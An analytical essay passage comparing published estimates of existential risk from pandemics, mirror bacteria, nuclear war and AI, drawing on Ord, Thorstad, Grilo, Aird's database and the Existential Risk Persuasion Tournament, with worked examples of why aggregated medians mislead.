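Few people seem to want human extinction, and it's unclear whether even Aum Shinrikyo, the standard example, did. Millett and Snyder-Beattie write that the cult sought biological weapons expressly to cause human extinction. ÓhÉigeartaigh writes that it wanted to kill everyone except its own several thousand members. Thorstad denies that it sought to destroy humanity. A group that plans to survive would have to protect itself from its own weapon, and anything that protected its members might protect other people too.

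Permanent collapse would require fewer deaths than extinction. ÓhÉigeartaigh describes two scenarios from work by Gopal and colleagues. In the first, a fast-moving outbreak disrupts food, water, power and policing. In the second, most of humanity catches a disease before anyone notices it. Either could bring down governments while leaving many millions alive. But a pandemic would leave farmland, buildings and libraries intact and wouldn't block sunlight, so survivors would have a better chance of rebuilding than after a nuclear war.

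### Thorstad's critique and the replies

Thorstad finds no argument in Ord's discussion of engineered pandemics that leads to 1 in 30. Ord describes laboratory escapes, but the Gryphon assessment, a study of about a thousand pages commissioned by the US government, modeled at most 80 million deaths and did not mention existential risk. Ord describes the size of the Soviet programme, but Thorstad quotes a weapons expert who concluded that it never produced a weapon that would change the outcome of even a single battle. Ord suggests that states might build a doomsday pathogen as a deterrent, but nuclear weapons already deter attacks and are much easier to aim. Ord also asks what will happen when the growing number of people with access to biotechnology includes a group like Aum Shinrikyo, but Thorstad objects that Ord doesn't show that such a group could cause an existential catastrophe.

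Steven Byrnes objected on the forum that Thorstad was using past technology to judge a risk that runs to 2100. A weapons programme in 2085 would have very different tools from the Soviet one, and amateur biology could be much more dangerous by then. Nobody could have direct evidence of that today, even if it were certain to happen. Vasco Grilo answered that vaccines and protective equipment would improve too, and that researchers could look for measurable trends, such as whether accidents become more common as costs fall. He expected the risk to rise but still thought Ord's number was high.

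Another exchange was about delivery. Peeter Laas, who has a doctorate in gene technology and has advised an EU member state, argued that the Soviet Union stockpiled tonnes of pathogens because an attacker needs a large and sophisticated system to release them, and that without one an attack would remain a regional incident at most. Jeff Kaufman replied that this overlooks contagious diseases, which need only a small release to start spreading. His reply answers the point about quantity, but a contagious disease would still have to spread despite quarantine and reach isolated communities.

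Several readers challenged Thorstad's claim that most experts are deeply sceptical of Ord's figure. One found that the supporting post relied on two papers, with seven authors in total, and a panel of four experts. Another pointed out that specialists in a forecasting tournament had put the risk of extinction from an engineered pathogen by 2100 at 1%, which is too close to Ord's 3.3% to count as deep scepticism. A third complained that Thorstad offered no estimate of his own.

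Thorstad is right that Ord doesn't derive 1 in 30 from evidence in his text, but a much lower number could still be wrong. Thorstad starts from the view that most events have a negligible chance of ending humanity, so a high estimate needs strong evidence, while Byrnes starts from the prospect of much more powerful biotechnology, for which past attacks are a poor guide. We can't tell from the historical record which starting point is better, and anyone who uses a background figure of several percent relies mostly on a judgement about technology that doesn't exist yet.

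### Mirror life

In *Confronting risks of mirror life*, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (December 2024) warned about mirror bacteria, which had hardly featured in earlier discussions of existential risk. Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. Known life builds its proteins and DNA from one form of each building block, and a mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout.

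Immune systems recognise many microbes by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to stop mirror bacteria, whose molecules are reversed. Organisms that normally prey on bacteria might also be unable to attack them. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports the group's conclusion that mirror bacteria could spread invasively and cause lethal infections in humans, animals and plants. Living far from other people would then protect someone much less than it does against a human disease, and crops could also be damaged.

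Nobody has built a mirror bacterium. Two of the paper's 38 authors wrote in Think Global Health that building one could become possible within 10 to 30 years, and that some of the group had spent years working towards it. Most researchers who might have made one therefore meant no harm. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II* calls making mirror bacteria the only well-intentioned project its author knows of that could cause a catastrophe without any malice.

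The warning led to more scrutiny of the idea. *Mirror bacteria report call for a global discussion about possible risks* (2024) lists events planned for 2025 at the Institut Pasteur in France, the University of Manchester and the National University of Singapore, where scientists would examine the findings and discuss prevention. *Moderately skeptical of risks of mirror biology*, a forum reply, stresses that the report specifically concerns mirror bacteria that feed on existing organic matter. Mirror viruses are very unlikely to be a threat, partly because they could not use the cells of ordinary organisms to reproduce. According to the post on catastrophic risk, recent efforts have greatly reduced the chance that a well-meaning scientist will finish developing mirror bacteria.

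None of the 2017 calculations would have captured the risk from mirror bacteria, because the accident rates came from research on potentially pandemic pathogens and the power laws came from terrorism and war. Mirror bacteria could spread through the environment, so an outbreak might not count as a pandemic in the usual sense. A table of risks from that time could have included them only in its residual, the share set aside for unforeseen causes.

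Someone updating such a table should usually move the new risk out of the residual for unforeseen causes instead of adding it to the total. If the table listed 3% for engineered pandemics and 2% for unforeseen causes, and mirror life now seemed to carry a 0.5% risk, the residual would fall to 1.5% and the total would stay at 5%. The total should rise only if the discovery suggested that the original 2% was too low. It should fall if scientists recognised the danger and so decided not to build the organism.

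## Risk tables drawn up by individual researchers

Toby Ord's estimates for nuclear war, climate change and engineered pandemics come from a table in his book *The Precipice* (2020). The table covers existential risk over the next 100 years, including an allowance for risks he could not name. Aird (2020), then a researcher at Convergence Analysis, copied the figures into a database of published estimates.

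| Cause of existential catastrophe | Ord's estimate | Percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Stellar explosion | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 0.0000001% |
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0001% |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
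| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 3.3% |
| Other human-made causes | 1 in 50 | 2% |
| Unforeseen human-made causes | 1 in 30 | 3.3% |
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 | 10% |
| Total | 1 in 6 | 17% |

The eight named causes other than AI add up to about 3.7%, mostly from engineered pandemics. Other and unforeseen human-made causes add 5.3 points, almost 60% of the total background risk of about 9%. With AI included, the sum is 19%, a little more than Ord's total, because simple addition double-counts futures in which more than one catastrophe would have happened. If the risks were independent, the chance of at least one would be about 18%, or roughly 1 in 6.

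### How Ord reached his figures

Ord broke down two of the estimates in an interview with 80,000 Hours. For nuclear war, he multiplied a 5% chance of a full-scale war this century by a 2% chance that such a war would end humanity's potential. He had expected a higher figure before he researched the book. For AI, he multiplied a 50% chance that people create something more intelligent than humanity this century by a 20% chance that humanity then loses control of its future. The 50% matched surveys of AI experts and the public, and he based the 20% on how hard researchers were finding it to align AI with human values.

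Ord's figures already allow for humanity's efforts to protect itself, and he wrote that they would have been substantially higher if he had assumed people would carry on as they were. Someone who uses his 9% as the background risk therefore can't also credit AI with defences he expected people to build anyway. His figures for other causes also describe a future that may well contain very powerful AI, whereas the background risk in the break-even formula should describe a future without it.

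Ord claims only that his estimates are the right order of magnitude, and says that each could easily be three times too high or too low. Aird, in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, found even that surprisingly precise. He also pointed out that estimates of the largest risks can be too high by a larger factor than they can be too low. An estimate of 1 in 10 could be a hundred times too high but not a hundred times too low.

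The lines also overlap in ways that the table doesn't show. Ord guessed that ruling out war between great powers would remove about a tenth of all existential risk, or 1.7 percentage points. That is 17 times his figure for nuclear war, so most of the danger from great-power war must be counted in other lines, such as engineered weapons or AI. He also guessed that solving climate change might remove between 0.1 and 1 point.

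### The "other" and "unforeseen" risks

Aird lists five kinds of risk under "other": permanent dystopias, nanotechnology, microbes brought back from other planets, aliens, and radical scientific experiments. If five causes share a 2% risk, at least one must account for 0.4% or more, which is four times Ord's figure for nuclear war. Aird suspected that dystopias and nanotechnology were the larger risks. Physics experiments probably contribute very little. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites analyses of one particle collider that put the chance of catastrophe between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 50 million. Cosmic rays also regularly collide at much higher energies without harm.

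Some of the "other" risk may come from AI. Aird couldn't tell whether "unaligned AI" covered people who deliberately use obedient AI to seize power. If Ord counted a permanent dictatorship established this way as a dystopia, a comparison with AI should treat it as AI risk rather than background risk.

The argument for a large allowance for unforeseen risks is that people keep inventing dangerous things. A list of existential risks drawn up in 1900 would have included neither nuclear weapons nor engineered viruses. ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks that technologies not yet developed are plausibly the greatest direct risk of human extinction. This is a reason to expect some unforeseen risk, but it gives no basis for choosing between 1 in 30 and 1 in 300. If the "other" and "unforeseen" risks were each a tenth of Ord's figures, the background risk would fall from 9% to 4.2%.

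Ord's estimate for other environmental damage, which includes resource shortages and species loss, is also partly an allowance for unknown risks. Aird suspected it was too high, though he admitted he had no real argument. ÓhÉigeartaigh found no plausible direct route from such damage to extinction, and reported that Ord worries about it mainly as a source of threats nobody has identified.

### Ord's 2024 reassessment

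In a 2024 talk, *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord reviewed four of his estimates. He judged that the risk from climate change had fallen and the risk from nuclear war had risen. For pandemics and AI, he judged that some changes had raised the risk and others had lowered it.

On climate change, Ord cited lower emissions paths and the IPCC's narrowing of its range for climate sensitivity, which had been 1.5 °C to 4.5 °C when he wrote the book. A reader replied that the IPCC now expected severe impacts at lower temperatures than before. Ord called this a serious negative update, said the recent run of record heat also increasingly worried him, and suggested that "mixed" might describe climate change better as well.

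For nuclear war, he pointed to Russia's invasion of Ukraine and the likelihood of a new arms race. The MacArthur Foundation, which had provided about 45% of the funding for reducing nuclear risk, had also left the field. His 2020 figure was low partly because scientists knew of no way for a war with existing arsenals to cause extinction, but he warned that arsenals might now grow a great deal.

The COVID-19 pandemic gave Ord reasons for both worry and hope. Public-health institutions performed worse than he had expected, governments spent little on preparing for the next pandemic, and risky research on modified viruses continued much as before. However, several teams produced vaccines within a year, while the fastest previous vaccine for a disease that had none took ten years. He also saw promise in cleaner indoor air and in genetic sequencing that can detect an unknown virus. But he thought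 language models could make it easier for malicious people to engineer a pathogen.

In 2020, Ord described a threat from AI agents trained to pursue goals. By 2024, the leading systems were language models, which had absorbed a great deal about human values from human writing and didn't act as agents by default. He expected people to build agents out of them, and developers have since done so, which makes the shift to language models less reassuring. He also weighed growing interest from governments against a dangerous race between the largest technology companies.

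Ord gave no new numbers. He had rounded most of the original estimates to the nearest factor of ten, and thought that none of the risks had changed by that much. He also didn't revisit the "other" and "unforeseen" lines, so the estimates for the largest part of his background risk still date from 2020. Even if the nuclear risk had tripled, the background risk would rise only from 9.0% to 9.2%.

### Vasco Grilo's much lower estimates

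Grilo puts the risk of extinction from nuclear war at about 6 in a trillion a year, or roughly 1 in 1.7 billion over a century. Ord's figure is about 1.7 million times as high, though it also covers permanent collapse. Grilo puts the risk from supervolcanoes at about 3 in 100 trillion a year.

He reached the nuclear figure by combining a three-step calculation of how a war might cause extinction with an estimate based on the history of war.

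| Step | Probability | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| A country or group uses a nuclear weapon in a given year | 1.31% | Forecasts on the website Metaculus |
| The world then can't produce enough food, even if people share it equally | 4.22% | Simulation of the war's size, its soot and the harvests |
| The famine causes human extinction | 1 in 1 million | A typical mammal species lasts about a million years |

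The product is about 5.5 in 10 billion a year. Grilo separately estimated the risk of extinction from any war at 6 in 100 trillion, based on the share of the world's population that past wars killed each year. He then took the geometric mean of the two estimates, which is 6 in a trillion.

The last step of Grilo's calculation is the weakest, because it uses a typical species' risk of extinction in an ordinary year, which doesn't measure humanity's chance of surviving the worst famine in its history. Luke Oman, a scientist who has modelled nuclear winter, put the chance that a severe nuclear winter would kill everyone between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000, according to Aird's database. With Oman's higher figure, Grilo's calculation would give a risk of about 1 in 180,000 a century. That is still far below Ord's estimate, but nearly 10,000 times Grilo's final one.

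The geometric mean also pulls the result towards the smaller number. An ordinary average would be 47 times as high. One commenter on Ord's talk objected that giving almost any weight to models with higher risks would raise Grilo's estimate enormously. Even a one-in-a-million chance that Ord's 1 in 1,000 was right would contribute a risk of 1 in a billion a century, more than Grilo's entire estimate.

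Grilo answered that a model's predictions affect how much weight it deserves, and that the history of war makes a high extinction risk implausible. He has also complained that when a specific route to extinction turns out to be unlikely, people tend to fall back on routes that nobody understands well enough to check. That is a fair criticism of some arguments for high estimates, but an estimate as low as his requires great confidence that no such route exists.

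The history of war can't easily provide that confidence, because the estimated risk depends heavily on the curve fitted to the data. When Grilo fitted a power law to the 33 deadliest years between 1400 and 2000, he got an annual extinction risk about 2,700 times the war estimate he used. In *Can a war cause human extinction?*, he argues against a much higher figure from the political scientist Bear Braumoeller, whose power law gives any one war a 3 in 10,000 chance of killing at least 8 billion people. At one new war every two years, the annual risk would be more than two billion times Grilo's war estimate. Grilo thinks power laws exaggerate the largest wars, partly because the curves have no upper limit.

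The forecaster Linch Zhang used human height to show how extending a curve can mislead. Men average about 172 cm, and their heights closely follow a bell curve. That curve makes a height of 242 cm practically impossible, but another commenter noted that several people born since 1980 have grown taller than that. Grilo replied that he would have avoided this mistake because he had looked only at the extreme end of the record. Zhang argued more broadly that biology gives reasons, independent of the curve, why nobody could grow to a kilometre, but no comparable law limits how many people a war can kill.

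The blogger titotal makes a similar point about new technology in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*. Counting the deaths that AI has caused so far would probably give a tiny extinction risk, but only for today's AI, not for the future systems that people worry about. For AI, Grilo instead starts from the extinction rate of mammals and raises it tenfold, to 1 in 100,000 a year, because a more capable AI might displace humans as one species displaces another. His estimates for AI and nuclear war differ so much largely because he based them on different histories.

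### Why the top of a ranking may be too high

titotal also has a statistical reason to distrust Ord's largest figures. Suppose that ten hazards each carry a true risk of 1 in 10,000, and that each estimate is equally likely to be ten times too high or ten times too low. At least one estimate will almost certainly be ten times too high, and it will come top of the ranking. Statisticians call this the optimizer's curse.

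titotal (2026) simulated such a ranking in *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?* and found that the top threat was overestimated by a median factor of more than 50,000. The result depends on guesses about how widely true risks vary and how large the errors in the estimates are, but the factor was still over 100 under milder assumptions. titotal calls the factor highly uncertain and says the article is not rigorous science, so it does not justify dividing Ord's figures by 50,000. The direction of the error is more credible than its size. The error would affect estimates for both engineered pandemics and AI, which is at the top of Ord's table, so correcting for it could lower estimates of AI's own risk as well as of the risk AI might remove.

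### ÓhÉigeartaigh's review

ÓhÉigeartaigh's 2025 review covers most of the hazards in Ord's table but offers no estimates of its own. He says robust probabilities are hard to produce because some catastrophes are extremely rare, others have no precedent, and several may interact.

His conclusions match the broad pattern of Ord's table. He considers extinction from natural causes extremely unlikely and is far less certain about human-made causes. But he finds it unclear how plausible extinction from nuclear war, pandemics or environmental damage is, and thinks it would be very hard for even several of them together to kill everyone. The review therefore somewhat supports Ord's ordering of the risks, but doesn't support a background figure as specific as 9%.

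### Aird's database

Aird's database shows how far other researchers' estimates differ from Ord's. The table below uses the May 2020 version and includes only estimates of extinction or existential catastrophe over roughly a century.

| Hazard | Lowest estimate | Highest estimate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroids and comets | 0.0001% | 0.00013% | 1.3 |
| Climate change | 0.01% | 0.1% | 10 |
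| Nuclear war | 0.005% | 1% | 200 |
| Supervolcanoes | 0.00003% | 0.01% | 330 |
| Natural pandemics | 0.0001% | 0.05% | 500 |
| AI | 0.05% | 50% | 1,000 |
| Engineered pandemics | 0.0001% | 3.3% | 33,000 |

The estimates agree most closely on asteroids, whose paths astronomers can measure, and least closely on engineered pandemics, which account for most of the background risk that Ord assigns to named causes. The close agreement on climate change is less meaningful because it rests on only two estimates. The AI figures are now mainly of historical interest because they all predate the changes that Ord described in 2024.

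Most of the lowest figures come from a 2015 report by Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong, who also estimated a long list of risks. Their figures for causes other than AI add up to about 1%, a ninth of Ord's total. Nearly all of that comes from 0.5% for ecological catastrophe and 0.5% for uncertain risks, so about half of their total also has no specific cause. Their ecological figure is five times Ord's estimate for other environmental damage, while their figure for engineered disease is about 33,000 times lower than his.

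Some of the spread comes from differences in what people estimated. The astronomer Martin Rees gave civilisation no better than even odds of surviving this century, which is different from giving extinction a 50% chance. Other entries measure how much of humanity's future potential a hazard would destroy on average. Aird warns that it is often unclear exactly what an estimate covers.

Copying can also introduce mistakes. The database lists Millett and Snyder-Beattie's highest estimate for pandemics as 8 in 100,000 a year, but their figures give that risk for a century, so the entry overstates it a hundredfold. Aird also guessed that the estimate was for natural pandemics, but it was for pandemics started by laboratory accidents.

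### Estimates that follow earlier estimates

Aird thinks that many of the people who gave estimates had read one another's work, so their estimates are unlikely to be very independent, and a long list of them can look like more evidence than it is. In *Database of existential risk estimates*, he describes how often people cited the 2008 survey of researchers, which apparently had only 13 participants. He believes that it influenced his own choice of career. He expected Ord's table to take over that role, perhaps for another dozen years, and said that learning Ord's views had already moved his own a long way towards them.

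Agreement between such estimates is weak evidence that they are right. ÓhÉigeartaigh notes that Ord's total of 1 in 6 is close to the 2008 survey's 19% chance of extinction by 2100. Ord and the survey may have reached similar answers independently, or Ord may have drawn on views that the survey helped to spread. The estimates may also share a bias, since the people who produce them tend to be those who worry most about the risks.

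Repetition can make a number look firmer than its author intended. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, estimated that failure to align AI reduces the expected value of the future by about 10%. He said at the time that he had made the figure up, calling it "kind of a random number". Another researcher pointed out in a comment on *Nuclear weapons problem profile* that an estimate credited to him had come from a poll of his colleagues, and that his own estimate was lower.

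Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), whose review of methods supplied many of Aird's entries, found that researchers still often cite poorly made estimates when better ones exist. CSER, the existential risk research centre at Cambridge, warns users of the database not to repeat its figures as facts or combine them without checking how they interact. Averaging every entry for a hazard would count the same judgement several times if some estimators borrowed it from others. Aird published a blank version of his spreadsheet and put the link to it first so that readers could write down their own estimates before seeing anyone else's.

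## Surveys and forecasting tournaments

Ord's table records one person's judgement, whereas a survey combines many, which helps if respondents make different mistakes. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) asked participants at a conference on global catastrophic risk in Oxford for their best guess at the chance that each kind of disaster would kill a million people, a billion people or everyone before 2100. The table shows the medians for the two worse outcomes.

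| Cause | At least a billion deaths | Extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons based on molecular nanotechnology | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 5% | 5% |
| All wars, including civil wars | 30% | 4% |
| Engineered pandemic | 10% | 2% |
| Nuclear war | 10% | 1% |
| Nanotechnology accident | 1% | 0.5% |
| Natural pandemic | 5% | 0.05% |
| Nuclear terrorism | 1% | 0.03% |
| All causes | not applicable | 19% |

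The survey's estimates were 5% for AI and 19% overall. If the causes are independent, that leaves about 15% for everything else, three times the risk from AI. In Ord's table, the risk from AI is slightly higher than the risk from all other causes together. When the organisers asked for policy advice, some respondents wanted to avoid funding technologies such as AI and nanotechnology. Others wanted crash programmes to put these technologies in the right hands and make them usable against other catastrophic risks, an early version of the argument that AI could offer protection.

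The survey is now mainly of historical interest. Its respondents, apparently only 13, had all chosen to attend a conference about catastrophes. Sandberg and Bostrom left out blank answers, though some people may have left a line blank because they thought the risk was zero. They also warned of unpacking bias, the tendency to give a category more probability when it is split into named parts. Much of the background risk came from nanotechnology (5.5% for weapons and accidents together), which had no separate line in Ord's table twelve years later.

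### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a much larger tournament with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. The experts were 32 specialists in AI, 12 in biological risk, 12 in nuclear risk and 9 in climate, and 15 people who studied long-run risks in general. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the results. The economist Matt Clancy used the tournament's forecasts in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023). He called them the gold standard for estimating the risk of biological catastrophe, though he added that they were not necessarily correct.

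The tournament had four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone. They then debated in online groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. Next, the organisers merged each superforecaster group with an expert group for a second round of debate. Finally, everyone submitted individual forecasts again. Teams also wrote up their main arguments, and the organisers gave prizes for good explanations.

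Rewarding accuracy was harder because the organisers could not check a 2022 forecast about 2100 for decades, and could never reward a correct forecast of extinction. For dates beyond 2030, they therefore used reciprocal scoring, in which participants also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say and scored higher the closer they came. The rationale is that someone who thinks hard about a question should be better at predicting what other careful people will conclude.

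In both groups, the people who scored best on this measure tended to give lower risks. The top fifth of superforecasters gave a median of 0.088% for extinction from AI by 2100, and the top fifth of AI experts, only five people, gave 0.24%. Superforecasters did better than the experts because they were better at predicting other superforecasters; the two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts. Hadshar, writing with the institute, points out that this may have nothing to do with accuracy, since superforecasters are a fairly small social group and have often discussed forecasts with one another.

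### What the superforecasters expected

The organisers defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a population below 5,000. The extinction forecasts therefore exclude a permanent collapse with survivors and a permanent AI takeover that doesn't kill everyone.

These are the superforecasters' median forecasts for 2100.

| Cause | Catastrophe | Extinction |
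|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.0018% |
| Other natural causes | 0.05% | 0.0043% |
| Sum of the medians above | 7.98% | 0.47% |
| All causes, as a separate question | 9.05% | 1% |

Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe, but only a fifth as likely to cause extinction. As a rough guide, dividing the median forecast for extinction by the median for catastrophe suggests that about 1 in 54 nuclear catastrophes would end in extinction, compared with about 1 in 6 AI catastrophes. Much of the discussion concerned remote populations, and one team noted that two million people live in the Sahara and about ten thousand in tribes without outside contact. A nuclear war would probably spare many such people, while a hostile AI could in principle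 hunt them down, although several teams doubted that it would have any reason to.

The experts gave higher figures. The median nuclear expert put extinction from nuclear weapons at 0.55%, seven times the superforecasters' figure, and a nuclear catastrophe at 8%, only twice theirs. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk* suggests that the two groups may have disagreed more about nuclear winter than about the chance of war, which would fit the scientific dispute over soot. AI experts put extinction from AI at 3%, and the median across all experts for extinction from any cause was 6%.

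Ord's 0.1% for nuclear war is close to the superforecasters' 0.074%, but his 3.3% for engineered pandemics is 330 times their figure. The gap is partly because Ord included permanent collapse and looked as far as 2120. Even so, the superforecasters' figures do not include most of the background risk that Ord attributed to named causes. Their forecasts for natural hazards, including disease, add up to about 0.006%, which is well within the limits from the survival record.

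Forecasts from different panels of superforecasters sometimes conflict. The panel that Williams and colleagues surveyed in 2024 gave a 1% chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people by 2045. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 1.83% chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than a tenth of humanity, or about 800 million people, by 2050. The far worse event received the higher probability. The longer period doesn't explain this, because the 2022 forecast would still be about 1.4% if scaled to 21 years. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual was necessarily inconsistent, but the medians are clearly not precise to within a factor of two.

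### Why the medians do not add up

The superforecasters' medians for the named causes of extinction add up to 0.47%, less than half of their 1% for all causes. Some of the rest may be an allowance for unforeseen dangers, like the one in Ord's table, and the total also covers hazards without a line of their own, such as climate change. But a gap like this can appear even if nobody expects an unforeseen danger, because medians for separate causes need not add up to the median for the total. If three forecasters each worry about a different cause, the median for every cause can be close to zero even though all three give a higher total.

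| | AI | Nuclear war | Disease | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First forecaster | 0.90% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 1% |
| Second forecaster | 0.05% | 0.90% | 0.05% | 1% |
| Third forecaster | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.90% | 1% |
| Median | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 1% |

All three forecasters attribute their whole 1% to named causes, but the medians for those causes add up to only 0.15%, because only one person in each column is worried and the median doesn't reflect how high that person's estimate is. Averages would add up to 1%, but a few extreme answers can dominate an average. Across all the tournament's participants, the average forecast of annual extinction risk was almost six times the median, even after leaving out the people who answered exactly zero.

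The medians for separate causes can also add up to more than the median for the total. If one forecaster gives 2% each to AI and nuclear war, a second gives 2% to AI alone and a third gives 2% to nuclear war alone, the medians for the two causes add up to 4%, but the median total is 2%. The experts' forecasts of catastrophe may have a similar problem. Their medians of 12% for AI and 8% for nuclear weapons already equal their 20% for all causes, leaving nothing for disease. The sum is even less meaningful because different specialists answered for each hazard.

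This affects the size of the bar for AI. Adding up the superforecasters' medians for everything except AI gives a background extinction risk of about 0.09%, while subtracting AI's 0.38% from the 1% total gives about 0.62%. If the background risk is 0.09%, AI's own risk is four times the risk it could protect people from. If it is 0.62%, AI would lower the total risk by removing more than about 61% of the background risk. Choosing between the two figures would require calculating each superforecaster's total without AI and taking the median of those totals, which can't be done from the published medians.

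### The worst pandemics as a side question

The forecasts for engineered pathogens come from a weaker process than the others. The institute's funders worried that a detailed debate could give attackers ideas, so the organisers kept questions about catastrophe and extinction from pathogens out of the main tournament and asked them in surveys before and after it. Participants did not debate those questions in teams or write shared explanations for them.

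*What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* gives median estimates for extinction from engineered pathogens of 0.01% among superforecasters and 1% among biorisk experts. Fourteen biorisk experts completed the first survey and only seven the second. The 1% figure, which one of Thorstad's readers cited against him, is weak evidence of what infectious disease specialists generally believe, because so few experts answered and the organisers had recruited some of their experts from people who already studied existential risk.

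Between the two surveys, the superforecasters' median for engineered pathogens fell about tenfold, while the experts' rose slightly. The superforecasters' median may have fallen partly because the main tournament asked about less deadly outbreaks, such as a pathogen that kills more than 1% of the population. Months of thinking about how hard it would be to kill the last few thousand people may also have changed their view. The experts' median could have risen simply because of which seven people stayed.

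### If people build general AI

The 0.38% and 3% forecasts for AI include futures in which nobody builds very capable AI this century, but the break-even comparison requires the risk if people do build it. After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arrived by 2070. They defined AGI as cheap AI that could fully replace human labour, or that changed the world about as profoundly. The answers come from a subset of participants, whose median forecasts without this assumption were lower than those of the full groups.

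| Extinction from AI | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| By 2100, with no assumption | 0.225% | 2% |
| By 2100, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
| By 2200, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 3% | 7% |

These figures weaken the case for AI. The superforecasters' 1% for AI exceeds the 0.62% left for every other danger, and the AI experts' 6% is about twice the 3% left in the experts' total after subtracting AI's share. In both cases, counting only extinction by 2100, AI would add more risk than it removed even if it eliminated every other danger. However, subtracting medians is unreliable, as the worked example showed, and the experts' answer depends on how the question describes AI. When the organisers replaced AGI with a year of economic growth above 15%, the AI experts' figure for 2100 fell from 6% to 3%, about the same as for the other dangers.

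The last row suggests the groups may also imagine different kinds of danger. Extending the period by a century tripled the superforecasters' figure but raised the experts' by only a sixth. The superforecasters' answers look more like a state risk and the experts' more like a transition risk.

### Why the debate changed so few minds

Karger and colleagues found that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months, despite rewards for persuasive arguments. They suggest that participants looked mainly for evidence that confirmed their existing views, because forecasts about the more distant future carry less risk of embarrassment. In support, they note that those most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and overestimated how worried others were.

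The cause may be more ordinary. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part and was concerned about AI, wrote that the discussion was spread too thinly over 59 questions and that he met no one with substantial expertise in machine learning. He found that many superforecasters saw recent progress in AI as another round of hype, and he couldn't get them to look closely enough to understand why he disagreed. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* quotes him at length. His account covers only the groups he saw, but it's a reason to doubt that the superforecasters' resistance was a considered rejection of the best arguments.

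The institute then tried a more focused debate with 22 people, who each spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on AI risk alone. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, that the concerned group put the risk from AI by 2100 at 25%, the sceptics put it at 0.1%, and the two groups barely converged. Both groups expected AI to outperform people in at least 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, giving this probabilities of 88% and 90%. The most informative question they could find about events before 2030 would be expected to close only about one percentage point of the gap, so they did not disagree mainly about the next few years.

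The two groups were much closer about the next thousand years, over which the concerned group gave a 40% chance to a set of very bad outcomes from AI and the sceptics gave 30%. These outcomes included extinction, and a fall of at least half in the human population combined with a large drop in wellbeing. Someone who thinks AI will become very dangerous, but only slowly, can therefore give a low forecast for 2100. Such a person also has little reason to expect AI to provide much protection against other risks this century.

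### How the wording changes the numbers

Few people have practice distinguishing a risk of 1 in 1,000 from a risk of 1 in 100,000. Karger warned that researchers don't know how to obtain good forecasts of very unlikely events, and that the tournament's figures could be too high or too low. In a parallel survey, American college graduates gave a median risk of extinction from nuclear weapons of 1% by both 2030 and 2050, perhaps because 1% was the smallest number they considered. When the organisers asked for odds instead of percentages in another version, and gave examples of rare events, the public's estimates of extinction risk fell by about six orders of magnitude.

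An effect that large would be bigger than every other disagreement about these risks. It should be smaller among superforecasters, who are used to working with probabilities, and among experts who had already settled on a number. But the organisers did not run the same test on either group, so nobody knows how much smaller it is.

Surveys of AI researchers have a similar weakness. Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that advances in AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Another group of respondents estimated the chance of the same outcome happening because people could not control advanced AI. Their median was 10%, although this narrower event can't be more likely than the broader one. The survey had far more respondents than the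 tournament had AI experts, but its figures include permanent loss of power as well as extinction. It also gives no estimate of the risk from nuclear war or disease to compare with AI's.

### How accurate the forecasters have been

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares these answers with the forecasts. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did much better than the educated public. Individually, neither superforecasters nor experts beat two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other assuming that current trends would continue. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's, which is some reason to prefer group medians to one person's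 estimates.

Both groups underestimated progress in AI, and superforecasters did so by more.

| Outcome | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

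The forecasters made the opposite mistake about climate technology. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 and experts expected 0.60 million, but the machines captured only 0.01 million. Since the forecasters did not underestimate all technological change, their error about AI partly reflects how they saw AI in particular.

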